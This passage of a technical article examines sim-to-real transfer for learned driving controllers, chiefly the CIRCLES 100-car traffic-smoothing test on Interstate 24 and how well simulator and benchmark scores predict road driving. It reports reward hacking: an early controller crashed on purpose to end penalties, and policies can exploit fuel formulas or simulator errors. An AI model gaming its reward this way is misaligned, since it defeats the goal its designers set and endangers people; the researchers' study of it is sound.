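DriveVLM-RL completed fewer test routes in CARLA after the adaptation. It completed 57% with perfect maps and its original controls, 37% with the new controls, and 27% with both the new controls and camera-based maps. The original policy completed 20% when given camera-based maps without any adaptation, so the full method recovered only a small part of the loss. In four towns where it had not trained, the policy's success rate was between 0% and 10%, with or without the new maps and controls. The team acknowledges that the van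 did better because its tasks were short, slow and mostly straight.

Huang's team also derives a guarantee for the transfer, which has the same weakness as the simulation lemma. One of its terms is

2·R·d / (1−g)²,

where R is the largest possible reward per step and d is the total variation distance between the maps in training and those on the road. With the team's discount factor of 0.98, a distance of just 0.01 makes this term 50R. That is also the largest return any policy could earn, so the guarantee is empty unless the two sets of maps match to within 1%.

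A flat map also can't properly represent anything above the road. The projection treats every pixel as part of the ground, so a traffic light ends up in the wrong position or vanishes. Of DriveVLM-RL's 30 final test drives in CARLA, 13 ended because the car ran a red light. A better camera-to-map network might fix this with little change to the policy, but that network would have to learn from real images.

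## The case for a narrow learned controller: 100 cars on Interstate 24

Most of the policies described so far had to steer, and many also had to handle junctions, traffic lights or pedestrians. A fourth group of engineers gives the policy a much smaller job. It uses a short list of numbers to choose a speed for one car on a motorway. It then passes that speed to a cruise control that already works on the road, while a human steers.

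Each of these restrictions removes part of the sim-to-real gap. The policy receives no images, so unrealistic rendering cannot affect it, and it does not steer, so the simulator does not need kerbs or lane markings. If the policy outputs a speed that is too high, the cruise control underneath still brakes for the car in front.

Narrowing the controller's task also makes log replay more trustworthy, because motorway drivers respond mainly to the car ahead and much less to the one behind. A simulator can therefore replay the recorded speeds of the car in front of the controlled car, however the policy drives, and lose little realism. It only has to simulate how the cars behind react.

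Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and their partners worked up in stages to a November 2022 test with 100 full-size cars. In an experiment published in 2019, they trained policies for a simulated roundabout and ran them, without further training, in a scale model of a city. According to *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024), a policy trained with random noise in its observations and actions cut travel time by 5% compared with one trained without noise. In 2021 the team put a learned speed controller on four full-size cars on Interstate 24, near Nashville, Tennessee. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) reports that this controller saved about 11% of energy in simulation, and that replaying the cars' recorded drives in the simulator showed only a small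 gap between simulation and the road.

### Traffic jams with nothing at the front

The policy's task was to smooth stop-and-go waves. In dense traffic, when one driver brakes slightly, each driver behind brakes a little harder until someone has to stop. The stop then travels backwards along the road, even though nothing is blocking the road. *Designing, simulating, and performing the 100-AV field test for the CIRCLES consortium* (Ameli, McQuade and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 22 cars drove round a 230-metre circle. Small variations in speed grew from car to car until they formed a wave.

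One car can interrupt this process by leaving a larger gap and slowing down gently. By the time it reaches the stopped cars, they have started moving again, and the drivers behind it never have to stop. *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017) tested this on a ring with a single automated car. A hand-written controller took over the car partway through each experiment. Across three experiments, the standard deviation of the cars' speeds fell by between 49.5% and 80.8%. Traffic flow rose by 14.1% and 9.8% in two of them and fell by 2.5% in the third.

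A ring is an easy place to do this because cars can't overtake or leave. The CIRCLES consortium, which included Berkeley, Vanderbilt, Temple and Rutgers universities and engineers from several carmakers, wanted to repeat the result on a motorway. The U.S. Department of Energy, which contributed $3.5 million, said the consortium aimed to cut energy use by at least 10%.

### One recorded driver and 24 modelled ones

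Lichtle, Wu and colleagues (2024) object that earlier work on smoothing traffic used closed rings or invented disturbances. The CIRCLES simulator takes its disturbances from real drives on a 14.5 km stretch of Interstate 24, in which an instrumented car recorded its own speed and the speed and distance of the car in front. In the single-lane simulator, a lead vehicle replays the speeds from one of these drives. A car controlled by the policy follows it, and 24 modelled human drivers follow that car.

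The modelled drivers use IDM, the car-following rule that also drives the traffic in Waymax and nuPlan. It sets each car's acceleration to

a·[1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²],

where v is the car's speed, v₀ is the speed the driver would like, s is the gap to the car in front, a is the driver's maximum acceleration and δ controls how it fades near v₀. The gap the driver wants, s*, grows with speed and with how fast the car is closing in. On an empty road the last term is nearly zero, so the car accelerates towards v₀. If the gap shrinks to half of s*, the last term is 4 and the car brakes at three times a or more.

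The team chose driver settings that made small disturbances grow from one car to the next, and added random noise to the accelerations, because calmer drivers would produce no waves to smooth.

This policy never changes lane, so it cannot exploit the braking of IDM cars by cutting in front of them, but it can come to depend on the cars behind it never overtaking. On a real motorway, drivers in the next lane tend to move into large gaps. The team therefore built a lane-changing model from data and used it to check whether its controllers still worked when cars moved in and out of the lane.

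This simulator runs much faster than a model of the whole motorway, and Jang and her co-authors say it needs no calibration. They trained the network with PPO on some of the recorded drives and kept others for evaluation.

### Five versions of the controller

Even such a small job took five attempts. The table shows the main changes and what happened in simulation.

| Version | What the network chose | Change to the reward | Result |
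|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Acceleration | Charges for the car's own fuel and for accelerating or braking | Cars crashed to avoid further charges, and opened large gaps |
| 2 | Acceleration | One point for every step; a charge when the gap was too small or too large | Crashes continued, and most controllers increased fuel use |
| 3 | Acceleration | Charge for the fuel of all 25 cars; longer horizon | No crashes; 20% more miles per gallon overall; always kept the largest gap allowed |
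| 4 | Acceleration | Small charge for the size of the gap | Reasonable gaps; 23% more miles per gallon |
| 5 (deployed) | Speed and gap settings of the cruise control | Charge for departing from a target speed | Reasonable gaps; 23% more miles per gallon |

The first version crashed because its reward contained only penalties. Suppose the controller loses half a point per step and a crash ends the episode. It then loses 50 points if it crashes after 100 steps, but 500 if it drives safely for 1,000. It can therefore score higher by crashing early, which is a case of reward hacking in a task with just one lane and two reward terms.

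Cars in the second version still crashed, even though a point for every step should have given them a reason to avoid it. Some of its controllers also saved fuel for their own car but not for the traffic as a whole. The third version counted the fuel used by the 24 cars behind, and its cars didn't crash. It also had a longer horizon and received the leader's recent speeds, so it is unclear which change stopped the crashes.

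The deployed version earned, at each step,

r = 1 − c₁·a² − c₂·(v − v_target)² − c₃·F − c₄·P.

Here a is the car's actual acceleration. Squaring it penalizes one hard stop more than several gentle ones. The next term squares the difference between the car's speed and a target from a central server, so an error of 4 m/s is penalized sixteen times as much as an error of 1 m/s. F is the average rate at which the 25 cars burn fuel. P is 1 when the gap is below a minimum or above a maximum, and 0 otherwise. The coefficients c₁ to c₄ weight the terms. A controller trained only to save fuel would stop the car, so the target speed and the maximum gap keep it moving.

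The team also had to keep the policy from exploiting the fuel formula. A real car's fuel consumption jumps at each gear change, and a policy can save simulated fuel by varying its speed to suit one gearbox. In traffic with a mix of cars, that would create the waves the policy is supposed to remove. The researchers therefore fitted smooth curves to the fuel data, under which driving at a constant speed uses the least fuel.

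### Adjusting the cruise control

The first four versions controlled acceleration directly, which only a few of the available vehicles allowed. The team then gained access to a fleet of Nissan Rogues whose adaptive cruise control settings it could change electronically. Adaptive cruise control holds a set speed unless the car in front is slower, and then keeps a set distance from it. The fifth version chose that speed and one of three distances, about 1.2, 1.5 or 2.0 seconds of travel, which is 36, 45 or 60 metres at 30 m/s.

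Having the network adjust the cruise control's set speed made it possible to run the controller on nearly 100 cars instead of a few. It also left tracking the car in front to a system that Nissan had already developed for ordinary drivers. However, the network had less precise control, because it could not command gentle braking directly, only lower the set speed and wait for the cruise control to respond. To support as many types of vehicle as possible, the team also stopped giving the network the distance and speed of the car ahead, although the cruise control still used them. The network's only information about the car ahead was whether there was one within about 80 metres.

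The reward could still include the gap, because it was available in the simulator even though it was not an input to the network. The network had to learn driving behavior that usually kept the gap reasonable.

The controller received the car's speed, the current settings, its recent speeds, accelerations and speed requests, and the server's advice about what lay ahead. At low speeds, these inputs came to 34 numbers, a small fraction of what the Tartu policy received. Few of these numbers depend on anything hard to simulate.

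The server's program, called the speed planner, calculated target speeds for the car's position and for points 200 metres, 500 metres and 1 km ahead. It combined outside traffic data with reports from the test cars and sent the targets over the mobile phone network, according to *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles (CAVs)*. The outside data were averaged across all lanes and over stretches of 500 to 800 metres, and they arrived about three minutes late, in which time a car at 30 mph travels a mile and a half. The planner could therefore warn of slow traffic ahead but probably could not locate a single wave.

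The deployed controller switched between two networks at 60 mph. In simulated free-flowing traffic, the low-speed network cut fuel use per mile by 25% to 29%, but it did so by slowing traffic by 28% to 34%. The team therefore used a second network above 60 mph, which left free-flowing traffic almost unchanged.

### From the trained network to the car

The team trained the network in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, and exported it to ONNX, a format that other software can read. Each car had a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, which ran the network through the Robot Operating System (ROS). Two other programs translated between ROS and the car's internal data network. A custom circuit board then turned the network's choices into voltages that changed the cruise control's settings. The first installation took one person about five hours, according to Ameli and colleagues,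 and one connection used doorbell wire.

At each stage, the engineers could give the original network and the converted one the same inputs and check that the outputs matched. Test drives then exposed numerous bugs that could not have existed in the simulator. For example, the network needed the car's acceleration, but the team did not read it directly from the car's data network, so they had to estimate it from the change in speed over the last 0.4 seconds. This made the value slightly out of date.

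Some test drivers found the controller uncomfortable, so the team restricted the speed setting to between 15 mph below and 5 mph above the car's average speed over the last second. A second limit then kept the setting between 20 and 73 mph.

Suppose a car has averaged 40 mph over the last second. The setting must be between 25 and 45 mph, so a request for 65 becomes 45 and a request for 10 becomes 25. If the car speeds up to 45, the upper limit rises to 50, so the car approaches 65 gradually.

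When traffic averages 15 mph or less, the limits fix the speed setting at 20 mph, whatever speed the network requests. At an average of 12 mph, for example, the first pair of limits allows at most 17 mph, and the second pair then raises this to 20. The network can still choose the following distance, but the stock cruise control does nearly everything else. Any smoothing through the speed setting therefore has to happen before the car reaches the slowest part of a wave.

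The cruise control protected mainly against speeds that were too high. If the network set the speed to 73 mph behind a car doing 30, the cruise control would still follow at 30. But if the network set it to 45 mph while the car was doing 60 on an open road, the cruise control would slow to 45, and the cars behind would have to brake. The lower limit reduced the severity of such mistakes but did not prevent them. Every car always had a human driver, who steered and could take over.

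### Five mornings in November

The CIRCLES team called its experiment the MegaVanderTest. More than 700 people applied to drive, and 170 completed the training. They drove loops on Interstate 24 from about 6:30 to 9:30 a.m. The learned controller was meant to operate only westbound, towards Nashville, the direction of the morning traffic.

A fleet of 100 cars can itself disturb traffic. Ameli and colleagues calculated that if all 100 drove the same loop, they would make 176 arrivals an hour at each set of traffic lights where they turned around. At one of these junctions, only 355 vehicles an hour normally turned left. The planners expected a long queue, so they split the cars between two overlapping routes.

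Throughout the week, a small group of cars tried out changes before the main fleet received them.

| Day | Main fleet | Cars trying changes | Faults the team listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Over 80 cars on stock cruise control | 5 | Slow response from the cruise control; default target speeds or none; unreliable direction flag; speed setting of 59 mph at a full stop |
| Tuesday | None, because of bad weather | 8 | None |
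| Wednesday | Over 80 cars with the learned controller | 10 | Some eastbound positions identified as westbound; server offline for about ten minutes |
| Thursday | Over 80 cars with the learned controller | 10 | Server slow to respond, or no response |
| Friday | 100 cars with the learned controller | 0 | None |

(The learned controller probably ran on slightly fewer than 100 cars on Friday. Other CIRCLES papers describe a mixed fleet of 100, and *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023) covers one car in it that used a hand-written controller.)

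At first, the direction flag marked a car as westbound if its latitude had increased since the last reading. In standstill traffic, small GPS errors could make the latitude appear to decrease, so the flag could turn the controller off in the congestion it was designed for. The team replaced this rule with a map of the westbound road and a vote over the last ten readings. The simulator had only one direction of travel, so training in it could not have revealed the fault.

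Thursday's problem affected the whole fleet at once. The planner's queries took more and more computing power until the server could no longer keep up, and target speeds arrived late or never. The policy itself was working correctly, so a better one would not have helped. By Friday the team had stored the query results for reuse, which made the queries over 100 times faster.

The delay in the cruise control is more like the vehicle dynamics problems described earlier. The acceleration-based versions had trained in a simulator where the car responded to commands instantly. The fifth version trained with an approximate model of the cruise control, but the real cruise control responded slowly enough that the team listed the delay as a fault on Monday. The list of changes for the following days does not include a correction for it.

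### How much it saved in simulation

Before the test, the team compared its candidates in three simulated situations with 4% of cars automated. The table shows results for the deployed pair of networks, compared with traffic made up only of modelled human drivers. Where there are two figures, they come from two versions of the speed planner, which the team later combined.

| Situation | Fuel per mile | Flow of traffic | Average speed |
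|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | −2.9% | +14.7% | +9.2% |
| Stop-and-go wave | −17.5% and −23.0% | +1.7% and +2.7% | −2.1% and −2.3% |
| Free flow | 0.0% and +0.2% | +1.6% and +1.5% | +0.3% and +0.4% |

The fuel percentages that Jang's team calls gains in fuel economy are actually reductions in fuel per mile. In the better of the two wave results, cars went from 37.9 to 49.2 miles per gallon, which is 30% more miles per gallon but 23% less fuel per mile. The 8.2% saving that the team highlights for the bottleneck is for the low-speed network alone, while the pair of networks used on the road saved only 2.9%.

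The controller therefore worked as intended when there was a wave to smooth and had little effect without one. But the comparison used only a few recorded drives (the paper mentions two), so it is hard to know how typical these savings are. In another simulation based on real congestion from Interstate 24, cars got 9.1% more miles per gallon.

It is also unclear whether this job needed RL. Of the hand-written controllers in the same comparison, the one that did best in the stop-and-go wave cut fuel use there by 12% to 15%, less than the learned controller, and by only about 1% in the bottleneck. Several others beat the learned controller in the bottleneck, with cuts of 4% to 5%, but cut fuel use by only 9% to 11% in the wave. The team also trained a network to imitate a hand-written controller that had live data about the traffic ahead. The hand-written controller saved an average of 16.6%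 of energy over ten situations, and the network saved 14.5% using only what its own car could measure.

The best argument for a learned controller comes from an earlier simulation of a Californian motorway. The team trained a network with 10% of cars automated and with traffic beyond the jam moving at 5 m/s. It cut average fuel consumption by 25%, and it kept saving fuel when the researchers changed the share of automated cars or the speed of the traffic ahead. A hand-written controller did about as well at those other speeds, but only because the researchers gave it the right speed each time. Caltrans' *A Roadmap For Flow Smoothing Via Connected And Automated Vehicles(CAV) In California* (2023) concludes that the trained controllers transfer well to new environments. These results support that conclusion, at least for new simulated environments.

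The motorway would be harder than the simulated tests. The researchers expected only 1% to 3% of the cars in traffic to be automated, compared with 4% in simulation, and drivers on the real road can move between four or five lanes.

### What 276 cameras recorded

Interstate 24 was a good place for this test because 276 cameras on 40 tall poles film a 4.2-mile stretch of it. Software turns the video into tracks, which record each vehicle's movements. It produced about 600,000 tracks every morning. Most are short because bridges and the joins between cameras split a car's journey into several tracks. The average track lasts 18 seconds and covers 311 metres.

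The researchers could measure the traffic in great detail, but they could not see how the same traffic would have behaved without their cars. Comparing days would not solve this. Traffic varies a lot from one day to the next, and the only morning without the main fleet was Tuesday, when the weather was bad. (Jang and her co-authors do show that speeds on Tuesday clustered around 10 and 30 m/s, while Friday's were more evenly spread, but they warn that the weather may have affected this.)

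The team instead compared cars on the same mornings by their distance behind the nearest automated car with its controller switched on. If the automated cars smooth traffic, vehicles close behind them should drive more steadily than vehicles further back. The team grouped the distances into 50-metre bands and used data from 7 to 9 a.m. on Wednesday, Thursday and Friday, with more than 2.5 million data points in each band.

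Average speed, the spread of speeds and fuel consumption all rose steadily with distance from the automated car, which is the pattern a smoothing effect would produce. The team estimated fuel consumption from each vehicle's type, speed and acceleration and the slope of the road.

For Friday between 7 and 8 a.m., the researchers also calculated how widely speeds and accelerations varied together. They took only vehicles slower than 23 m/s (about 51 mph), to leave out free-flowing traffic, and fitted a bell-shaped distribution to the points. Their measure is the determinant of its covariance matrix, which equals

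(variance of speed) × (variance of acceleration) × (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between the two. It was 10.23 for vehicles up to 300 metres behind an automated car and 14.40 for those between 300 and 600 metres behind.

That is a 29% reduction, but the measure multiplies the variances of speed and acceleration, and each variance is the square of a standard deviation. If both variances fell by the same proportion and the correlation between speed and acceleration did not change, each standard deviation would be only about 8% smaller. A driver might not notice that difference, but it could still save fuel over thousands of cars.

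### Whether the automated cars caused the difference

The automated cars were closer together in slow traffic than in fast traffic. Suppose one passes a given point every 20 seconds. They are 600 metres apart when traffic moves at 30 m/s, and 200 metres apart when it slows to 10 m/s. Every driver in the slow traffic is then within 200 metres of an automated car, while half the drivers in the fast traffic are more than 300 metres behind the nearest one ahead. Sorting vehicles by their distance behind an automated car therefore partly sorts them by speed, so average speed would rise with distance even if the automated cars had no effect on other drivers.

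This matters for the fuel result because the team measured the rate at which cars burned fuel over time, not fuel per mile. A car doing 25 mph and burning 0.60 gallons an hour has a lower rate than one doing 30 mph and burning 0.70, but it gets fewer miles per gallon (41.7 versus 42.9). Lower consumption close behind the automated cars may only mean that traffic there was slower, and a percentage saving calculated from these distance bands would have the same problem.

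The determinant is better evidence, since leaving out the fast traffic removes much of the difference in speed. Some difference remains, because the comparison still includes both cars crawling at 10 mph and cars doing 50 mph. Bunching probably puts more of the crawling cars in the nearer group. This could bias the group toward looking more or less smooth, depending on how steadily those cars were crawling.

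Lane and time could also affect the comparison. The automated cars used only lanes 2, 3 and 4, so if the two groups contained different shares of each lane, ordinary differences between lanes could look like an effect of the controller. The number of automated cars on the road also changed during the morning, so the more distant group may contain more data from minutes when few of them were running and traffic differed for other reasons. Weather is unlikely to explain Friday's result, since both groups drove in the same hour. But a single hour may contain only a few large waves, and thousands of measurements of the same few waves are much weaker evidence than thousands of independent measurements.

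An analyst could help test some of this with the existing recordings by picking ordinary cars at random, treating them as automated, and repeating the calculation. If traffic was just as smooth behind them, bunching would be the likely explanation. Monday is an even better comparison, because more than 80 of the cars were running their stock cruise control. Jang's team compared Monday with Friday only in charts of overall speed. They write in the text that speeds varied less on Friday, but in the caption of Friday's chart they write that the standard deviation of speeds tended to be higher.

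The speed and fuel results also combine Wednesday, Thursday and Friday, although the speed planner was failing on Thursday. Separate results for each day would help to show whether the planner's advice mattered. If traffic behind the cars was as smooth on Thursday as on the other two days, the advice may not have mattered much. If it was less smooth, the combined figures understate what a working system can do.

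Jang and colleagues call their findings preliminary and say that further analysis might change their conclusions. The 9% energy saving in their conclusion comes from simulation, and they give no percentage for the road. Going by this paper, the consortium's 10% target therefore remains untested in real traffic. The test did show that a network trained in a one-lane simulator could run on top of the stock cruise control in about 100 ordinary cars, each with a driver, in rush-hour traffic.

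The ring-road experiment avoided the problem of establishing cause by switching control on partway through, so that each group of drivers served as its own comparison. On a motorway, researchers could switch the whole fleet's control on and off at random times, though they would need to do this over many mornings. The cameras can record ordinary traffic for comparison. *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) uses nine weeks of weekday rush-hour data from the same road in 2024. It does not analyse the test week, but a record of that length could show how much ordinary mornings differ without automated cars.

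## Whether simulator and benchmark scores predict driving on the road

On Interstate 24, nobody could observe how the same traffic would have moved without the automated cars. In a simulator, developers can make that kind of comparison by rerunning the same traffic at a junction with a different policy. They would therefore like to judge a policy mainly by its simulated driving, if they can show that the simulator is accurate enough.

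Some companies believe that simulator and benchmark scores can predict driving on the road. Waabi, which develops self-driving lorries, titled a 2025 post *Simulator realism: The new safety standard for the AV industry*. NVIDIA says that runs in its simulator AlpaSim are realistic enough to improve real-world validation. Critics answer that RL policies learn to exploit a simulator's errors for reward, and that tests in the same simulator then score this behaviour as good driving.

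A wrong simulator can mislead in either direction, according to Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a review of 235 studies. If it is kinder than the road, engineers get false confidence. If it is harsher, they get false alarms and spend their time on faults the policy doesn't have. (Most of the Tartu policy's red-light violations in CARLA were false alarms of this sort, since the two simulators had different rules.)

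### Appearance, behaviour and ranking

Calling a simulator realistic may mean that its images look right, that its road users behave like real ones, or that it ranks policies the same way road tests do. A simulator can do well on one of these and badly on another.

Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, tested how the appearance of rendered images affects a planner trained only on real ones. When Gaussian splatting renderings of the same views replaced the real camera images, the planner's accuracy at labelling roads, walkways and vehicles fell from 46.0 to 37.6 out of 100, but the score for its driving plans fell only from 62.3 to 61.0. When the views were rendered from positions where the human had not driven, labelling accuracy stayed about the same (36.9), but the planning score dropped to 44.2. The unfamiliar positions apparently affected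 planning more than the rendering did.

The best-known test of behaviour is the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, the realism contest in which Gigaflow and SPACeR took part. Entrants receive one second of recorded traffic and simulate 32 versions of the next eight seconds. The scoring software uses these versions to estimate how probable the recorded motion was, for features such as speed, distance to the nearest road user and distance to the edge of the road. If a recorded driver slowed to 5 m/s, an entry in which the car slows to about that speed in eight of the 32 versions scores better than one in which it always continues at 12 m/s.

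However, as with log replay, the recorded drivers can't respond to anything new, so simulated traffic can score well in the contest even if it yields too readily.

Ranking matters most to an engineer who has several policies and can put only one on the road. The figures below are invented and give the percentage of test routes that each policy completes without a fault.

| Policy | On the road | In simulator 1 | In simulator 2 |
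|---|---|---|---|
| A | 86 | 92 | 76 |
| B | 88 | 90 | 78 |
| C | 90 | 88 | 80 |
| D | 92 | 86 | 82 |
| Average | 89 | 89 | 79 |

An engineer who relied on Simulator 1 would choose the worst policy, even though its average score is exactly right. Simulator 2 scores every policy ten points too low, but this doesn't change their ranking, so the engineer would still choose the best one.

The usual measure of agreement is Pearson's correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the points lie to a straight line. For simulator 1 it is −1. Adding a fifth policy that completes only 20% of routes both on the road and in simulator 1 raises the correlation to 0.99, although the four viable policies are still in reverse order. A high correlation across policies of very different quality may only mean that the simulator separates good policies from very bad ones.

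*SimFoundry* (2026), a robotics paper, therefore also reports the mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, this measure finds the largest difference in road score between it and any policy that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, then averages the results over all policies. With the original four policies, simulator 1 scores 5 points and simulator 2 scores zero. Real simulators can resemble simulator 2. *DREAM* (2026) compared three robot-arm policies on two tasks and found correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 with no rank violations, even though simulated success was mostly 7 to 14 points too low. However, with only three policies, a random ranking has a one in six chance of being correct.

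### How the main tests keep score

Most published driving policies have scores from one or more of the tests below, none of which requires a vehicle.

| Test | What the policy receives | How other vehicles move | What the test covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement error | Recorded data | As recorded | One planned path |
| NAVSIM v1 | Recorded images | As recorded | One 4-second plan |
| NAVSIM v2 | Recorded images, then rendered ones | By IDM | Two 4-second plans |
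| nuPlan, closed loop | Exact positions and a map | By IDM, or as recorded | Several seconds of driving |
| Bench2Drive | CARLA's simulated sensor data | In reaction to the policy | A short route |

Displacement error is the distance between the planned path and the one the human drove, either averaged along the path or measured at its end. A plan 50 cm to the left of the human's path has the same error as one 50 cm to the right, though only one of them may hit a cyclist. A planner also gets full credit for continuing straight when the human did. On one popular dataset, a network that received only the car's speed and acceleration matched the best planners of its time.

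nuPlan's closed-loop score multiplies penalties for serious faults, such as causing a collision or leaving the road, by a weighted average of qualities such as progress and comfort. The policy receives exact positions, so the score contains no evidence about cameras or lidar.

NAVSIM uses a similar formula for policies that work from images. In its first version the score is

NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 5·EP + 2·C) / 12.

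NC is 1 if the planned path causes no collision, and DAC is 1 if it stays on the road. TTC is 1 if the car never comes too close in time to a collision, EP measures progress from 0 to 1, and C measures comfort. A crash normally brings the whole score to zero. A plan that makes no progress but meets every other criterion still scores 7/12, or 0.58. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) classes this version as an open-loop test because the policy plans once and receives no feedback.

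The second version adds what Cao and colleagues call pseudo-simulation. The policy first plans from a real image, and the software follows the plan for four seconds. The policy then plans again from several pre-rendered views, taken from positions up to two metres to either side of where the human driver ended up. Views closest to the end of the policy's first plan count most, and the software multiplies the scores from the two stages. Suppose the first plan scores 0.9. Of the two nearest views, one carries 70% of the weight and scores 0.8, and the other carries 30% and scores 0 because the policy crashes. That gives 0.56 for the second stage and 0.50 overall. The second stage tests whether the policy can recover from a small error, which the first version did not test.

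NAVSIM's second version also adds checks for traffic-light compliance, driving direction and lane-keeping, and ignores any violation that the human driver committed in the same scene. This exemption avoids penalising a car for crossing the line to pass a parked lorry, but Cao and his co-authors acknowledge that it can also excuse bad driving habits.

Cautious driving does well under these rules. On the public leaderboard in March 2026, an entry using SimScale, the method Tian's team developed for adding rendered scenes, scored 53.2 overall and 69.6 for progress on the real images. An older planner scored 84.1 for progress but only 25.1 overall. The top entry, a rule-based planner with exact knowledge of the scene, scored only 56.6 overall.

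Bench2Drive has 220 short routes in CARLA. Its driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a factor for each fault: 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A policy that hits a car and then finishes the route scores 60, while one that stops safely halfway scores 50, although few passengers would prefer the first journey. One protocol also multiplies the score by 0.7 for slow driving, while the other counts slow driving in a separate efficiency score. The planner Hydra-NeXt scores 65.9 under the first protocol and 73.9 under the second.

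### What one simulated score predicts about another

Quick open-loop tests would be more useful if they predicted the results of slower closed-loop tests. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Bosch, collected published results for planners that had been scored on both. It used Spearman's correlation, which compares only the planners' rank order.

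The reported correlation between displacement error and the Bench2Drive driving score is −0.36 over seven planners. A perfect predictor would give −1, since low error should go with a high score. The figures in the paper's table give −0.14 instead, and with so few planners neither value is distinguishable from zero. NAVSIM's first version was a much better predictor, with a correlation of 0.90 over eight planners. However, a sample of eight leaves a plausible range of roughly 0.5 to 0.98, and repeated runs of one planner on Bench2Drive can differ by about five points.

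SafeDrive showed the largest disagreement between the two benchmarks, ranking third of eight planners on NAVSIM and fifth on Bench2Drive. It had the best NAVSIM scores for avoiding collisions and staying on the road. Wang and his co-authors attribute the difference in rank to penalties for driving too slowly. Their explanation fits poorly, because most of the driving scores they compared follow a protocol that counts slow driving separately. Across all eight planners, NAVSIM's progress score predicted the Bench2Drive order better than its collision score did, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.45. The collision scores all lay between 97.8 and 99.5, so there was little variation to correlate with the Bench2Drive order.

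Cao's team tested a larger sample of 83 planners, both hand-written and learned, in pseudo-simulation and in nuPlan's closed-loop simulator. The two sets of scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.89. A single-stage version of pseudo-simulation reached 0.83, while displacement error had almost no relation to closed-loop scores.

There are reasons for caution about the 0.89 correlation. The planners received exact positions, so the comparison did not test whether the rendered images are good enough. Both tests also use nuPlan scenes and move the surrounding vehicles by IDM, so any mistake in IDM affects both scores. The group included ten simple baselines with fixed patterns of motion, which may have raised the correlation, as the hopeless fifth policy does in the invented example. Cao and colleagues do not claim that their score predicts driving in real vehicles.

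Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, obtained less favourable results. They trained variants of one camera-and-lidar network and compared each variant's errors on recordings with its driving score on 36 long CARLA routes. Across 82 variants, two error measures recommended by an earlier study correlated with the driving score at only 0.22 and 0.56. No earlier measure, including NAVSIM's formula, exceeded about 0.61.

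Their own measure, which gives more weight to errors where the network is uncertain, reached a correlation of 0.69. The team estimated uncertainty by repeatedly switching off random parts of the network and measuring how much its output changed. On an ordinary stretch of road the output barely changes, but at a junction with a half-hidden pedestrian it may vary widely, so an error there would count for more. Estimating uncertainty by comparing several separately trained networks instead raised the correlation to 0.80 but required more computation.

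NAVSIM's formula predicted CARLA driving well in one study and only moderately in the other, but the studies differ in almost everything else. Wang's planners were eight leading designs, which developers normally retrain for each benchmark, while Aich's were variants of a single design, some deliberately impaired. Wang's team also cites a 2025 report in which Waymo found a regular relation between open-loop error and closed-loop failures within one family of networks, but not across families. A coefficient measured on one group of policies is therefore a poor estimate for another group.

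comma.ai's experience is a useful warning about relying on recordings. Goff and colleagues compared a policy trained only on recorded driving with two trained in learned or reprojected simulators. The first was the most accurate on 1,500 held-out recordings, and it failed the closed-loop tests. The company put the other two on the road, where it collected about two months of data from 500 users.

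### Pairing a simulated run with a real one

All the coefficients so far compare one computer test with another. Testing whether scores predict driving on the road requires running the same policy in simulation and on the road. *DriveE2E* (2025), which presents a benchmark of real intersections rebuilt in simulation, gives two reasons for not doing this. Real traffic never repeats, so two policies can't face identical situations, and fitting a research network into a car requires different sensors and controls, as well as real-time safety guarantees.

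A team could compare policies without identical traffic by driving each one over the same routes many times in random order and comparing the averages. However, distinguishing a policy that succeeds in 90% of runs from one that succeeds in 92% takes about 3,200 runs of each by the usual statistical standards. Checking whether a simulator correctly ranks policies that perform similarly therefore takes a lot of driving, even though engineers need the ranking most when policies are close.

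Many studies do not fully compare simulation with reality. Of the 235 that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, 132 made some direct comparison. Only 55 used a reference whose three main parts (the scene, the sensing and the vehicle control) were all real, and "real" here can mean recorded data. Only nine studies were specifically about transferring a driving policy.

Policies that perform similarly in simulation can perform differently on a real track. In *Sim-to-real reinforcement learning applied to end-to-end vehicle control*, Kalapos, Gór and colleagues (2020) used PPO to train two lane-following policies for small robots, one with domain randomisation and one without. In simulation, both stayed on the track for the full 60 seconds, and they covered 15.5 and 15.0 metres. On a matching real track, the randomised policy lasted 54 seconds on average and covered 15.6 metres, while the other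 lasted 45 seconds and covered 11.4 metres.

Even on the real track, which policy did better depended on the measure. The policy without randomisation drove further in its own lane, 8.4 metres against 7.0, because the randomised one drifted into the oncoming lane in sharp bends and then came back. With six episodes for each policy, either difference may be partly luck. But the pattern matches Osiński's tests on a full-size car, in which simulator scores poorly predicted which policies were better.

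Aich's team also tested its measure outside the simulator, using a small indoor robot and a radio-controlled car on a pedestrian plaza. The uncertainty-weighted error predicted driving best in short, staged encounters with traffic lights and moving toys, but the plain average error better predicted the driving score on longer outdoor routes. The team says it still has to test full-size vehicles.

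In *Sim2Val*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA compared how the same policy drove full-size vehicles on the road and in simulated reconstructions of the same scenes. They used 138 real drives through intersections and 75 around bends, and measured the closest distance to another vehicle and the average distance from the middle of the lane. NVIDIA reports correlations between simulation and road above 0.9 for both measures, and 0.995 for the closest distance at intersections.

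These coefficients are impressive, but they cover less than the invented table does because they compare different scenes under one policy. At a crowded junction the car passes within two metres of another vehicle, while at a quiet one the nearest vehicle may be 30 metres away. A simulator rebuilt from the recordings starts with the same vehicles in the same places, so it will reproduce much of that difference even if it is bad at predicting what another policy would do. NVIDIA would have to pair simulated and real runs for several policies to show that the simulator ranks them correctly.

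### How simulation can make 100 road runs count for more

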